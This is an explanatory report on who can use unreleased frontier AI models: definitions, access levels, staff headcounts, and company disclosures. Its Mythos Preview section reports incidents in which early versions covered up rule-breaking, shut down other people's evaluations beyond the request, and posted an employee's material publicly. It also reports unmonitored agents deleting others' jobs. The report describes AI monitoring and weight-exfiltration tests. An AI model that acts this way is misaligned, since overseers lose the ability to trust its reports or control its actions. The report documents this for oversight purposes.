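# How Many People Can Use Unreleased Frontier AI Models, and Who They Are

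## What it means to have access to an unreleased model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI systems can do at the time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and they usually use a new model themselves before releasing it to customers. For weeks or months, only the company's staff and the people it chooses can use the model. The number of people with access is hard to establish from outside because companies disclose little. The words "internal", "unreleased" and "access" also have no settled meaning, so two careful counts of who can use the same model can differ widely.

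### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data. This produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the company. Further training shapes how the model answers, and some of it relies on data annotators, who usually work for outside vendors. They write example answers, or converse with the model through software called a human feedback platform and judge its responses. Some annotators may use a model before most of the company's own staff do.

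Internal use can begin before training finishes. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary on the EU's AI law, cites Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6. During late-stage training, Anthropic gave staff several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at successive points, and use broadened over time.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026), the company's policy on catastrophic risks from AI, describes how it tests a model before deployment. Evaluators typically test a copy that has no safety mitigations yet, to find out how dangerous the model could be at worst. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign the model a risk threshold. After reviewers have weighed the risk that remains with mitigations in place, one of the two approves deployment or asks for more work. Outside experts take part in the process where Meta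 thinks it appropriate.

Many such outsiders are red-teamers, whom a company asks to make a model fail or misbehave so that it can fix the weakness. They often get a less restricted model than customers eventually will. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that, in cybersecurity, outside evaluators and some early-access partners work with models whose safeguards the company has reduced. A helpful-only model is even less restricted, because its developer trains it to refuse few or no requests, mainly for safety testing.

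The time between first internal use and release varies a good deal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. It gives three weeks for GPT-5, but that is how long METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to it. OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer.

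Some models never reach the public. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold models. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to hold back their largest models because they would be uneconomical to serve and too easy for others to distil, which means using them to train cheaper models. The developer would instead distil its own models and sell the cheaper ones. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. These are forecasts from a small sample, but Delaney and colleagues also see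 an incentive to keep such models internal, since a company whose model speeds up its own research may not want to help its competitors.

Anthropic also told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, including Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its staff still use Model 2 "heavily". In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a second unreleased Anthropic model, Model 1, which Anthropic does not expect to deploy widely inside or outside the company. So we can infer very little about how many people use a model from a company's decision not to release it.

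### Competing definitions

Most writers on the subject use the term "internal deployment" but disagree about what it covers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available for use "exclusively within the developing organization", in line with an earlier definition by Stix and colleagues (2025). Meta likewise reserves the term for models "exclusively available to Meta personnel", but its glossary does not define "personnel", so it is unclear whether contractors are included.

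Read literally, "exclusively" means that a model stops being internally deployed when the first outside evaluator logs in, which commonly happens before release. Acharya and Delaney (2025), whose definition Pistillo presents alongside the others, avoid this problem by allowing for a few external experts to whom the company has given access.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count a model as internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks in the lab, meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure, such as engineering new models or generating training data. The model need not be exclusive to the lab because, they argue, one able to sabotage the next training run is a concern whether or not customers can also buy it. They use "unreleased models" separately for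 models available exclusively or near-exclusively to the developer. These raise a separate problem, because outsiders struggle to gauge what the most advanced ones can do and hence what a thief could do with them. Delaney and colleagues take a middle course, using "internal use" to cover unreleased models and also released ones that staff run with enhanced capabilities, expanded access or weaker safety filters.

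The choice of definition greatly affects who counts as having access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had been using the model since late February 2026, and on 7 April Anthropic announced that partner companies would get it. The table shows who would count under a strict reading of each definition.

| Definition | Before partners had access | After partners had access | If a general release had followed |
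|---|---|---|---|
| Available exclusively to the developer (Kwon and Casper; Meta) | Anthropic's staff | Nobody | Nobody |
| Performs privileged tasks inside the developer (Charnock and colleagues) | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's staff |
| Closed to the general public | Staff, contractors and any outside testers | The same people and the partners' staff | Only users of versions Anthropic kept back, such as helpful-only ones |

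Under the exclusivity test, the count here falls to zero even though more people have access. Charnock and colleagues' test suits their purpose, oversight of AI-run research, but it would still count staff who use a model that anyone can buy. The last row is the useful one for counting people who can use something the public cannot. An unreleased model is therefore a model or model version that the general public cannot use, whether it is awaiting release, limited to selected partners or kept internal. Internal deployment means making a model available for work inside the company that built it. A model can be internally deployed, unreleased, or both.

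Meta's list of deployment types includes "controlled deployment", in which a small percentage of a product's users get a model before everyone else, as in an A/B test. On a service with a billion users, one percent is ten million people. They are using a model that the general public cannot yet use, but usually without having asked for it or knowing which version they are using. They would far outnumber every other group, so it makes sense to count them separately.

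### Four levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from reading a model's answers to holding a copy of the model. The narrowest level is rating, in which a person reads answers, often two side by side, and says which is better. The rater may not have chosen the question.

At the next level of access, people can converse with the model by writing their own prompts, which lets them steer it, probe for weaknesses and learn what it can do. How much they can learn depends heavily on the safeguards. A helpful-only model in a plain chat window may be more dangerous in the wrong hands than a heavily filtered model with many tools.

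At the agent level, a person gives the model tools to run code, read files and act on other systems. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal model at this level may receive read access to the company's private code, write access to experimental code, and the ability to launch training runs. Some staff can also change a model's standing instructions.

Access to the weights is the highest level of access, and it differs in kind from the others because a company can end someone's use of a model by closing their account but cannot recall a copied file. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that halting internal use stops the harm that comes from use, but the risk of theft lasts for as long as the company holds the weights without strong security. Companies try to keep the group with access to the weights small. Anthropic reports that it has cut the number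 of accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data, but it gives no figure and counts human and automated accounts together. Meta writes that strict limits on access to the weights are incompatible with active development of a model in its most dangerous category, because development needs a broader team to interact with the model.

One person may hold several of these levels of access at once. A researcher might chat with a new model, run it as an agent on a codebase and have rights on the computing cluster that stores its weights, yet have no access to a more sensitive model. Adding the totals for each level can therefore count the same person more than once. If a company reports that 1,000 people can converse with a model, 400 can run it as an agent and 50 can reach its weights, the number of people with some form of access could be anything from 1,000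 to 1,450. It would be 1,000 if everyone in the smaller groups is also in the largest, and 1,450 if nobody is in more than one group.

### Who the people are

Most definitions focus on employees. Contractors work inside the company's systems under a contract with the company or a supplier, and Delaney and colleagues name them alongside employees as possible insider threats. Data annotators are formally contractors too, but they should be listed separately because their numbers can be very large, they rarely need access for anything beyond rating and conversation, and their employer is usually a vendor.

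Outside testers include individual red-teamers and organisations such as METR. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Companies give some customers early access to get feedback or, as with Mythos Preview, so that defenders have the model before attackers do. Government evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models for dangers to the public.

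The categories overlap in some cases. A freelance biologist whom a company hires to red-team a model for a month is a contractor for payroll purposes and an outside tester for most other purposes, so anyone counting carefully has to assign her consistently to one category.

### Counting on one day and counting over a year

A point-in-time count is the number of people who have access on a particular day, while a cumulative count includes everyone who had access at any time during a period. The two are close for a stable workforce, but the cumulative count can be much higher for annotators, who may come and go with each project.

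The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. They produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each. The number with access on a typical day depends on how long people stayed. For illustration, if they arrived at a steady rate and stayed an average of three of the eleven months, the number would be about 13,600. If they stayed an average of one month, it would be about 4,500. Some may have used only released models, since a missing filter does not show that a model was unreleased.

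Which count to use depends on the concern. The number of people with access today is more useful for judging what a user might do with a model now, or how many accounts a hacker could try to hijack. The cumulative count matters more for secrets, because people who have left still remember what the model could do.

### The "small trusted group"

Much of the case for letting insiders use models with fewer safeguards rests on assumptions about who those insiders are. Kwon and Casper explain, without endorsing the reasoning, that companies accept the risk because they control the environment and their users are "employees rather than anonymous actors". They then warn that an employee with the right permissions could use an internal system to cause harm.

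Describing the people who use unreleased models as a small trusted group implies that they are few, that they have been vetted, and that they share accountability. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

The size of the group with access is the easiest feature to measure but the hardest to judge, because nobody has defined how many people count as a small group. Fifty thousand people are a small fraction of the public that uses AI, but far more than any security team could know by name. METR objects to a few individuals deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems, and on that view a larger group might be an improvement. But a larger group also increases the risk of theft and misuse, because each additional person might steal or be tricked.

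Vetting is how a company learns about people before giving them access. The term covers both a background check on a permanent employee and a vendor's screening of a gig worker. The Next Web reports that outside vendors vetted the 50,000 people in the Anthropic case, so the company could be no more confident in those people than in the vendors' checks.

Accountability for misuse depends on who employs the user. An employee of the developer who misuses a model breaks company rules and can lose their job. An annotator answers first to the vendor, a partner's security engineer to the partner, and a government tester to a public agency. In those cases, the developer learns of misuse only if it monitors the traffic itself or the other employer reports it.

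## Headcounts of the frontier developers from 2023 to 2026

A developer's employees are easier to count than any other group that might use its unreleased models. Reporters ask companies how many people they employ, data firms estimate the number from career profiles, and a company preparing to sell shares tells investors. But headcounts don't show how many people have access, because some employees may be unable to use an unreleased model and many people who can use one are not employees. The roughly 50,000 people who used Anthropic's human feedback platforms in the year to April 2026 were more than nine times its September headcount. Staff totals are still useful because they limit how many of the users can be employees, and growth rates show how many of those employees are new.

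### Reported headcounts

The earliest figures come from the technology news site The Information, which reported late in 2023 that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 that year and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to two unnamed people with direct knowledge.

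Anthropic's newest figure has a firmer basis because it comes from the company's prospectus, the document that a US company must publish before it offers shares to the public. Anthropic filed the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports two staff totals from it: roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

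| Developer | Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Tetley, from the Financial Times |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | About 4,500 | The Information |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 | About 8,000 (plan) | Tetley, from the Financial Times |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
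| Anthropic | December 2023 | About 300 | The Information |
| Anthropic | December 2024 | About 940 | EconoTimes, from the prospectus |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | About 3,000 | The Information |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | About 5,300 | EconoTimes, from the prospectus |

The September figure deserves the most confidence, since investors can sue a company over serious errors in a prospectus. Other published numbers also support it. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue per employee as $6.6 million, based on twelve months of revenue and the latest headcount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) links to a report that puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion. Twelve months of revenue must be at least that much, so the headcount used in the ratio cannot have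 been much below $33.2 billion divided by $6.6 million, or about 5,000.

OpenAI has published nothing equivalent. It had not yet held its IPO in early December, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), and the newsletter writer Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that the market now expects it next year. Until then, public figures for OpenAI's headcount depend on what people tell reporters.

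The table omits Google DeepMind, the AI units of Meta and Microsoft, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The first three belong to public companies whose annual reports give one staff total for the whole group, and most of those people sell advertising, run data centres or write software unrelated to frontier models. xAI is part of SpaceX, where most staff build rockets and satellites. Using the parent companies' totals would make these developers look many times larger than OpenAI and Anthropic.

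### Growth rates and recent joiners

Anthropic grew from 300 people in December 2023 to 3,000 in May 2026, a tenfold increase in 29 months. At a steady growth rate, its headcount would have doubled about every 8.7 months. This doubling time is the number of months between the two headcounts, multiplied by the logarithm of 2 and divided by the logarithm of the growth factor, or 29 × 0.301 ÷ 1 in base-10 logarithms. The same formula works for any company that grows at a steady rate.

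A company's doubling time also gives the minimum share of its staff who joined recently. A company that doubles every 8.7 months is 2.6 times as large as it was a year earlier. People who worked there a year ago can make up at most 1 ÷ 2.6, or 39%, of the current staff, so at least 61% joined within the year. The true share is higher if anyone left, because new hires replaced them as well as filling new posts.

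The same calculation for other pairs of figures, taking The Information's late-2023 total for OpenAI as a December one, gives the following.

| Developer and period | Growth | Months | Doubling time | Joined in the past year, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February to December 2023 | 375 to 770 | 10 | 9.6 months | 58% |
| OpenAI, December 2023 to March 2026 | 770 to 4,500 | 27 | 10.6 months | 54% |
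| OpenAI, March to December 2026, if it meets its plan | 4,500 to 8,000 | 9 | 10.8 months | 54% |
| Anthropic, December 2023 to May 2026 | 300 to 3,000 | 29 | 8.7 months | 61% |
| Anthropic, December 2023 to September 2026 | 300 to 5,300 | 33 | 8.0 months | 65% |

OpenAI's plan to "almost double" its headcount would continue the pace of growth it had kept since 2023. The company would need to add 3,500 people in nine months, or about 90 a week, not counting replacements for those who leave.

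Anthropic's growth has sped up, so the steady-rate figures are probably too low for the past year. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies the company's workforce using internal data, and 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study, reports that Anthropic tripled in size over the preceding year. If it had about 5,300 people in September 2026, it had about 1,770 a year earlier. At least two thirds of the staff had therefore joined within the past year, and headcount had grown by about 3,500, or nearly 70 a week, compared with fewer than 100 a month during the first nine months of 2025.

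Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, also grew rapidly in 2023, from 150 to 275 people, The Information reported.

### Why press figures run behind

In its data on AI companies, the research group Epoch AI warns that staff counts appear only sporadically and that a count reported on one day may date from months earlier. For a company that triples its staff in a year, a count that is three months old is about a quarter too low.

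The Information's May 2026 figure for Anthropic looks like an example of this. If Anthropic's workforce tripled at a steady rate over the year to September, the company had about 3,500 employees in mid-May and had passed 3,000 in late March. The Information updated its chart of Anthropic's leaders on 18 May, but the total beside it may have been older.

The error grows when someone extrapolates from such a figure. To compare current staff with current revenue, Epoch AI assumes that a company has kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months. This is reasonable, but the result depends on the starting figure and its date. An analyst who started with 3,000 people in mid-May and applied the 8.7-month doubling time would have forecast about 4,300 for 30 September, a thousand fewer than Anthropic then reported.

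OpenAI's headcount is also uncertain, and no filing settles it. The Information reported on 16 July 2026 that OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees, the same number the Financial Times had reported in March. Either hiring had stopped or the July figure was out of date. If hiring had stopped, OpenAI would have needed about 640 net hires a month to reach its planned 8,000 employees by year-end, up from about 390 a month when the plan became public. If OpenAI had kept its earlier pace, it had about 5,800 employees in mid-July and about 6,800 by the end of September. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic is larger, since Anthropic's 5,300 is well above OpenAI's July figure and well below the projection.

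Payroll costs are an unreliable guide to headcount. Anthropic's personnel expenses reached $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports, nearly six times the figure for the same period of 2025, while its staff roughly tripled. Much of the increase in expenses came from stock-based pay, which rose by $1.9 billion.

### Estimates from career profiles

Data firms offer a more recent number for almost any company. To produce a profile-based estimate, a firm collects public career profiles, groups them by employer and discards people who say they have left. It then usually scales the total up to allow for employees who have no profile or have not updated it. The firm also uses job titles to sort people into departments and models their salaries. Each step can introduce errors, and several kinds appear in the published results for Anthropic and OpenAI.

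Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, put Anthropic at 4,747 employees in June 2026, 58% above The Information's figure from a month earlier. TrueUp, a technology jobs site that takes its count from another data provider, listed 4,000 in the summer. Working back from the prospectus figure of 5,300, assuming headcount tripled each year, gives about 4,000 for the end of June, so TrueUp was close, Revelio was too high and The Information was too low. Revelio's older quarterly figures are less accurate still.

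| Date | Best available count | Revelio Labs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | About 300 (The Information) | 729 | About 430 |
| December 2024 | About 940 (prospectus) | 1,341 | About 400 |
| September 2025 | About 1,770 (5,300 divided by three) | 2,467 | About 700 |
| June 2026 | About 4,000 (worked back from 5,300) | 4,747 | About 700 |

Revelio's total for Anthropic was more than double the reported headcount at the end of 2023 but only 18% too high in June 2026. The absolute difference changed much less. This pattern would fit several hundred profiles that name Anthropic but do not belong to its employees, since they would inflate the total by a smaller percentage as the real workforce grew.

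Revelio's geographical breakdown suggests who some of them are. It places 133 of Anthropic's employees in Sub-Saharan Africa, at a median salary of $14,000, and 189 in South Asia, at $18,000. The North American median is $222,000. Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia, the Arab states and North Africa together account for about 460 people. Some may work for Anthropic, but a salary of $14,000 seems too low for a company whose personnel costs came to about $1 million per employee in six months. More likely, many are data annotators or vendor staff who have worked on Anthropic projects and list the company on their profiles. If so, the estimate is wrong as a headcount but includes people who may have had some access to Anthropic's models.

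Sorting staff by job title causes another error. Revelio classes 29% of Anthropic's staff as engineering, 36% as sales and marketing and 35% as finance and operations. It has no research category, although Anthropic is a research company. Anthropic says technical teams make up more than half of its staff. The gap may exist partly because Anthropic gives some technical staff generic titles that are hard to classify, such as "Member of Technical Staff", which TrueUp lists for a new hire in July 2026.

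Revelio Labs (2025) undercounts OpenAI's staff because of the employer name it uses. It reported 464 employees for "OpenAI OpCo" in December 2025, about a tenth of the number that the Financial Times reported three months later. OpenAI OpCo LLC is a legal entity, and few people write the name of a legal entity on a career profile instead of "OpenAI". The page nonetheless uses OpenAI's own description of the company and lists 558 open job postings, more than the number of employees it reports. Its series gives 467 employees in 2023, 403 in 2024 and 463 in 2025, which would mean that OpenAI did not grow between 2023 and 2025.

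Revelio's figures also make Anthropic's growth look slower than it was. They show headcount rising 146% in the year to June 2026, which would mean that at least 59% of staff had joined within the year. The tripling in the company's own figures implies at least 67%. A study that used profile data to estimate how well insiders know one another, or how many had been through several rounds of security training, would overstate the size of the group and understate how recently its members had joined.

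### Tenure and turnover

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that the median Anthropic employee had been there for roughly nine months, EconoTimes reports. He inferred the figure from the company's age and growth, so it is not an independent check on the growth rates, but the arithmetic supports it. When a company grows steadily and nobody leaves, the median length of service equals the doubling time, because half the present staff joined since the company was half its size. Tripling in a year implies a doubling time of 7.6 months, and departures would shorten the median further, so Kedrosky's estimate is, if anything, slightly too high.

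Anthropic employees began using Claude Mythos Preview in late February 2026. Assuming its headcount was tripling at a steady rate, the company had about 2,800 employees at the time, so nearly half of its staff at the end of September had joined after internal use began.

Departures are harder to measure than growth because a change in headcount shows only hires minus leavers. The Information reports that senior technical and research leaders have left OpenAI in recent years, and that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders left it in 2020. These prominent cases are little evidence of how often ordinary employees leave. Profile data cannot reliably show turnover if the firm analyzing it cannot tell which profiles belong to employees. Vacancy counts also differ, with TrueUp listing 406 openings at Anthropic and Revelio 954.

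By a rough calculation, hundreds of people may have left Anthropic as it grew. The company added 5,000 people between December 2023 and September 2026, at a continuously compounded growth rate of about 1.04 a year. If growth was steady, its staff worked a total of about 4,800 person-years in that period (5,000 divided by 1.04). About 480 people would have left if annual turnover was 10%, and about 960 if it was 20%. The result for OpenAI between December 2023 and March 2026 is almost the same.

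The number of people who have worked at either company since the end of 2023 is probably between 10% and 20% larger than the number who work there now. That difference is small compared with the one for annotators, whose cumulative count may be several times the number active on a typical day. It is small because the companies have grown so fast that most people who have ever worked at them joined too recently for many to have left.

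### What the staff do and where they work

Anthropic is the only one of these companies with a published breakdown of staff by function, based on internal records. IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), another Chinese report on the study by Wilmers and colleagues, says that technical teams fell from 61% to 56% of staff. Anthropic attributes the fall to the normal growth of business functions as a company expands, and to coding tools that let non-technical employees build their own software.

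At a 56% share, Anthropic's 5,300 people include about 3,000 technical staff and 2,300 others. If the technical share was 61% in autumn 2025, the company then had about 1,080 technical staff and 690 others. On these estimates, the non-technical group has grown to 3.4 times its earlier size and the technical group to 2.8 times. More than four in ten employees now work in non-technical jobs such as sales, contracts or finance.

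OpenAI appears to be moving the same way, though no one has published its proportions. The Financial Times reported that new hires would work mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales, and Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the expansion to a push to sell to businesses. OpenAI also adds staff through acquisitions. In March 2026 it announced plans to buy Astral, which makes tools for programmers, and agreed to buy the security startup Promptfoo. Staff who join through an acquisition were first hired by another company, which may not have screened them with the security of a frontier model in mind.

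The typical recent hire, however, is a mid-career or senior specialist who has worked elsewhere and may do so again. After early 2025, junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical departments and from 27% to 9% of its new technical hires, because Claude now does much of the routine work that beginners used to do. By these figures, Anthropic has about 400 junior technical employees.

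腾讯科技 reports that Anthropic has kept its support staff small by using AI assistants, automated review and outsourcing of support tickets. The people who handle outsourced tickets are on a supplier's payroll, so the headcount of 5,300 excludes them.

Location is the weakest part of the evidence. Revelio puts 74% of Anthropic's people in North America and 9% in Northern Europe, but the doubtful profiles in low-wage regions lower both shares. OpenAI has more than a million square feet of offices in San Francisco, according to Tetley. If 8,000 people worked there, each would have 125 square feet, so the company has room for its plan. Floor space does not show how many desks are occupied, however.

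Job function is also a poor guide to how intensively someone uses AI. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, Anthropic's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Anthropic had about 4,700 staff at the time, so the agents' hours equalled those of some 28,000 people, although many of the agents may have run on released models. Non-technical employees were heavy users too, and would have needed half of each working week to read everything their Claude agents produced.

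## Company documents and surveys on which employees have access

The main evidence on which employees use an unreleased model comes from the companies themselves, since headcounts cannot show this. Companies publish risk reports, safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results, and some have answered an outside survey. Anthropic's disclosures are unusually detailed, and its account of Claude Mythos Preview shows how access to one model spread through a company.

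### Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff began using the model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. For 24 hours before the wider internal release, Anthropic limited the model to a small testing group.

For 24 hours, only the testing group could use Mythos Preview, and staff could not run it in agent tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model had improved so much during training that Anthropic worried it might damage the company's own systems. With earlier models, staff could use a snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready, and they could connect it straight to coding tools that act with little supervision.

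Meanwhile, a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. Alignment researchers study whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and interpretability researchers study its internal workings. The team gave the new model a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents and monitored how it handled them. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys, and it refused. Research leaders then reviewed the team's recommendation and allowed staff to use the model as an agent.

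The test missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it took down similar evaluations other people were running. In another, it posted an employee's technical material on a public web page, which the employee had not wanted.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. The worst behaviour is rare, so testers need a very large number of sessions to see it, and automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long sessions. The 24-hour limit led the team to focus on the most blatant failures, and a small group could not try the model in as many settings as the whole company later would. Restricting early access protects a company's systems but also limits what it learns about the model. Anthropic still thinks the test was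 worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models.

Anthropic is clearer about how staff used Mythos Preview than about which staff had access to it. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, describes the model as "widely deployed within Anthropic" for research and development, model training, security and deployment safeguards. Staff used it extensively as an autonomous agent, sometimes with little human involvement, but Anthropic did not let the model manage access permissions.

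All four of those areas are technical. If only technical teams used the model, that was roughly 1,600 of Anthropic's approximately 2,800 employees in late February. But non-technical staff also rely heavily on Claude agents, so the number could be much closer to the full staff.

Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of early versions covering up rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, so it must have scanned more than a million. Spread over 2,800 employees and six weeks, a million transcripts would be about 360 each, or eight or nine a day. But one person can run many agents at once, so 500 people running about 48 a day could have produced the same total. The scan may also have included sessions with other models. The figure therefore shows heavy use but is weak evidence of how many people were responsible for it.

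### Models 1 and 2

Anthropic disclosed two more internal models in a risk report published on 14 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report covers the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic does not expect to deploy Model 1 widely, even among its own staff. Mowshowitz writes that Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic may see little need to deploy it widely because staff already had models about as good.

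Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic uses it only internally. Axios reports that staff use both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. This suggests that many of them have agent-level access to Model 2, though Anthropic does not say which teams do.

Anthropic also gave staff access to Model 2 in stages, starting with parts of the company that had better controls. The review beforehand was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among key people. It relied mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier snapshots, because testers had little time with the version that staff were about to use.

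Mowshowitz questions this order. He argues that if internal use is the most dangerous stage, the main review should perhaps come before it, though he accepts that a fuller early review would be expensive. Anthropic's early test of Mythos Preview missed behaviour that staff were later exposed to, which is a reason to test for longer. But that behaviour emerged only when many people used the model in many settings, so a longer test by the same small group might have missed it too. Staged access is a compromise, because it adds users and settings gradually while limiting what the model can damage.

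| Model | Access inside Anthropic | Check before wide internal use | Access outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Wide | Tests run during training | General release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Small testing group, then wide from 24 February 2026 | 24-hour test by a small group | Selected partners |
| Model 1 | Not expected to be wide | No wide use expected | Not expected to be wide |
| Model 2 | Heavy use after a limited first stage | Short review, then limited deployment | None planned |

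### Model variants, monitoring and weights

A count of users also has to allow for variants of the same model. Mythos Preview had a helpful-only version with no safeguards, which Anthropic used in some of its tests for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, separately assesses Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for government users, and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests. Anyone could buy access to the standard Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, but the public could not use these variants, so they count as unreleased.

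The February report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those the company runs only internally. Its appendices list every Claude model by release date and include an inventory headed "Our AI models". The inventory helps readers work out how many separate groups of users there might be, but it does not give the size of any group.

Anthropic discloses more about how it monitors its staff's use of models. In August, its automated monitoring covered "most internal users", according to the report as quoted by Mowshowitz. One AI monitor read the model's output in every session where the model reasoned at length in the most common agent tools. Another read a quarter of the sessions in which the model might take a consequential action, including what the employee had typed. The system sampled a much smaller share of other traffic. Researchers in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems in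 check even if they misbehave, then read about 50 of the flagged sessions a week. That is about one a week for every 84 employees, if Anthropic had roughly 4,200 employees, an estimate for mid-July that assumes steady growth.

Some employees were outside this system. One of them gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, those agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff noticed when one of the agents deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents, and it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An employee's actual access can therefore be wider than the company intended, which a count based on written permissions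 would miss.

In 2026, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, but gave no figure. Standing access is permission that stays in place, rather than permission someone requests for a task and loses afterwards. The cut reduces the number of people who could copy the weights at any given moment, or whose stolen password would let an outsider do so. It may not change the number who could get approval if they asked.

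### OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed that in 2026 it withdrew internal access to a model and later restored it to a limited group. OpenAI had serious safety failures that year, which Mowshowitz writes led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The withdrawal shows that internal access can shrink quickly. Counts of the people with access before, during and after the withdrawal would have been very different, while a cumulative count of everyone who had ever had access would not have fallen.

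OpenAI's general rules for internal use depend on how dangerous it judges a model to be. In 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, that its safety framework requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached, or are forecast to reach, what it calls "Critical" capability. This applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. It said it had no such models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had any.

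That threshold seemed closer by August 2026, when OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported. If OpenAI applied its 2025 rule to Astra, the extra safeguards should have covered its own staff too, though the rule does not specify how many of them could keep using the model. In its answer, OpenAI mentioned no limits on employee access to less capable models.

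OpenAI also has helpful-only models. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025), OpenAI said it had used them to evaluate GPT-5's potential for misuse. When the institute asked whether OpenAI restricted access to these models, the company referred back to its answer about Critical capability, which does not address the question.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

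The institute grades AI companies on safety and sends them a survey, whose answers its reviewers take into account. Its questions on internal use distinguish "broad deployment", in which many teams in a company have a model for normal use, from "development access", in which only specific teams test or develop it. It then asks about broad deployment:

- whether outside safety tests finished before it began
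- what level of safety testing the company requires for it
- which safeguards the company requires, such as limits on helpful-only models and keeping logs of internal use for at least 30 days

For the July 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute (2025) published answers from OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also responded for the December edition, bringing the total to five. OpenAI gave the same answers about its rules and safeguards both times.

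| Company | Rules for broad internal use | Restricts helpful-only models | Keeps logs for at least 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI, July 2025 | Formal, but less strict than for release | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, July 2025 | No formal requirements | Did not select this option | Yes |
| OpenAI, July and December 2025 | Extra safeguards for models at or approaching "Critical" capability | No direct answer | No direct answer |

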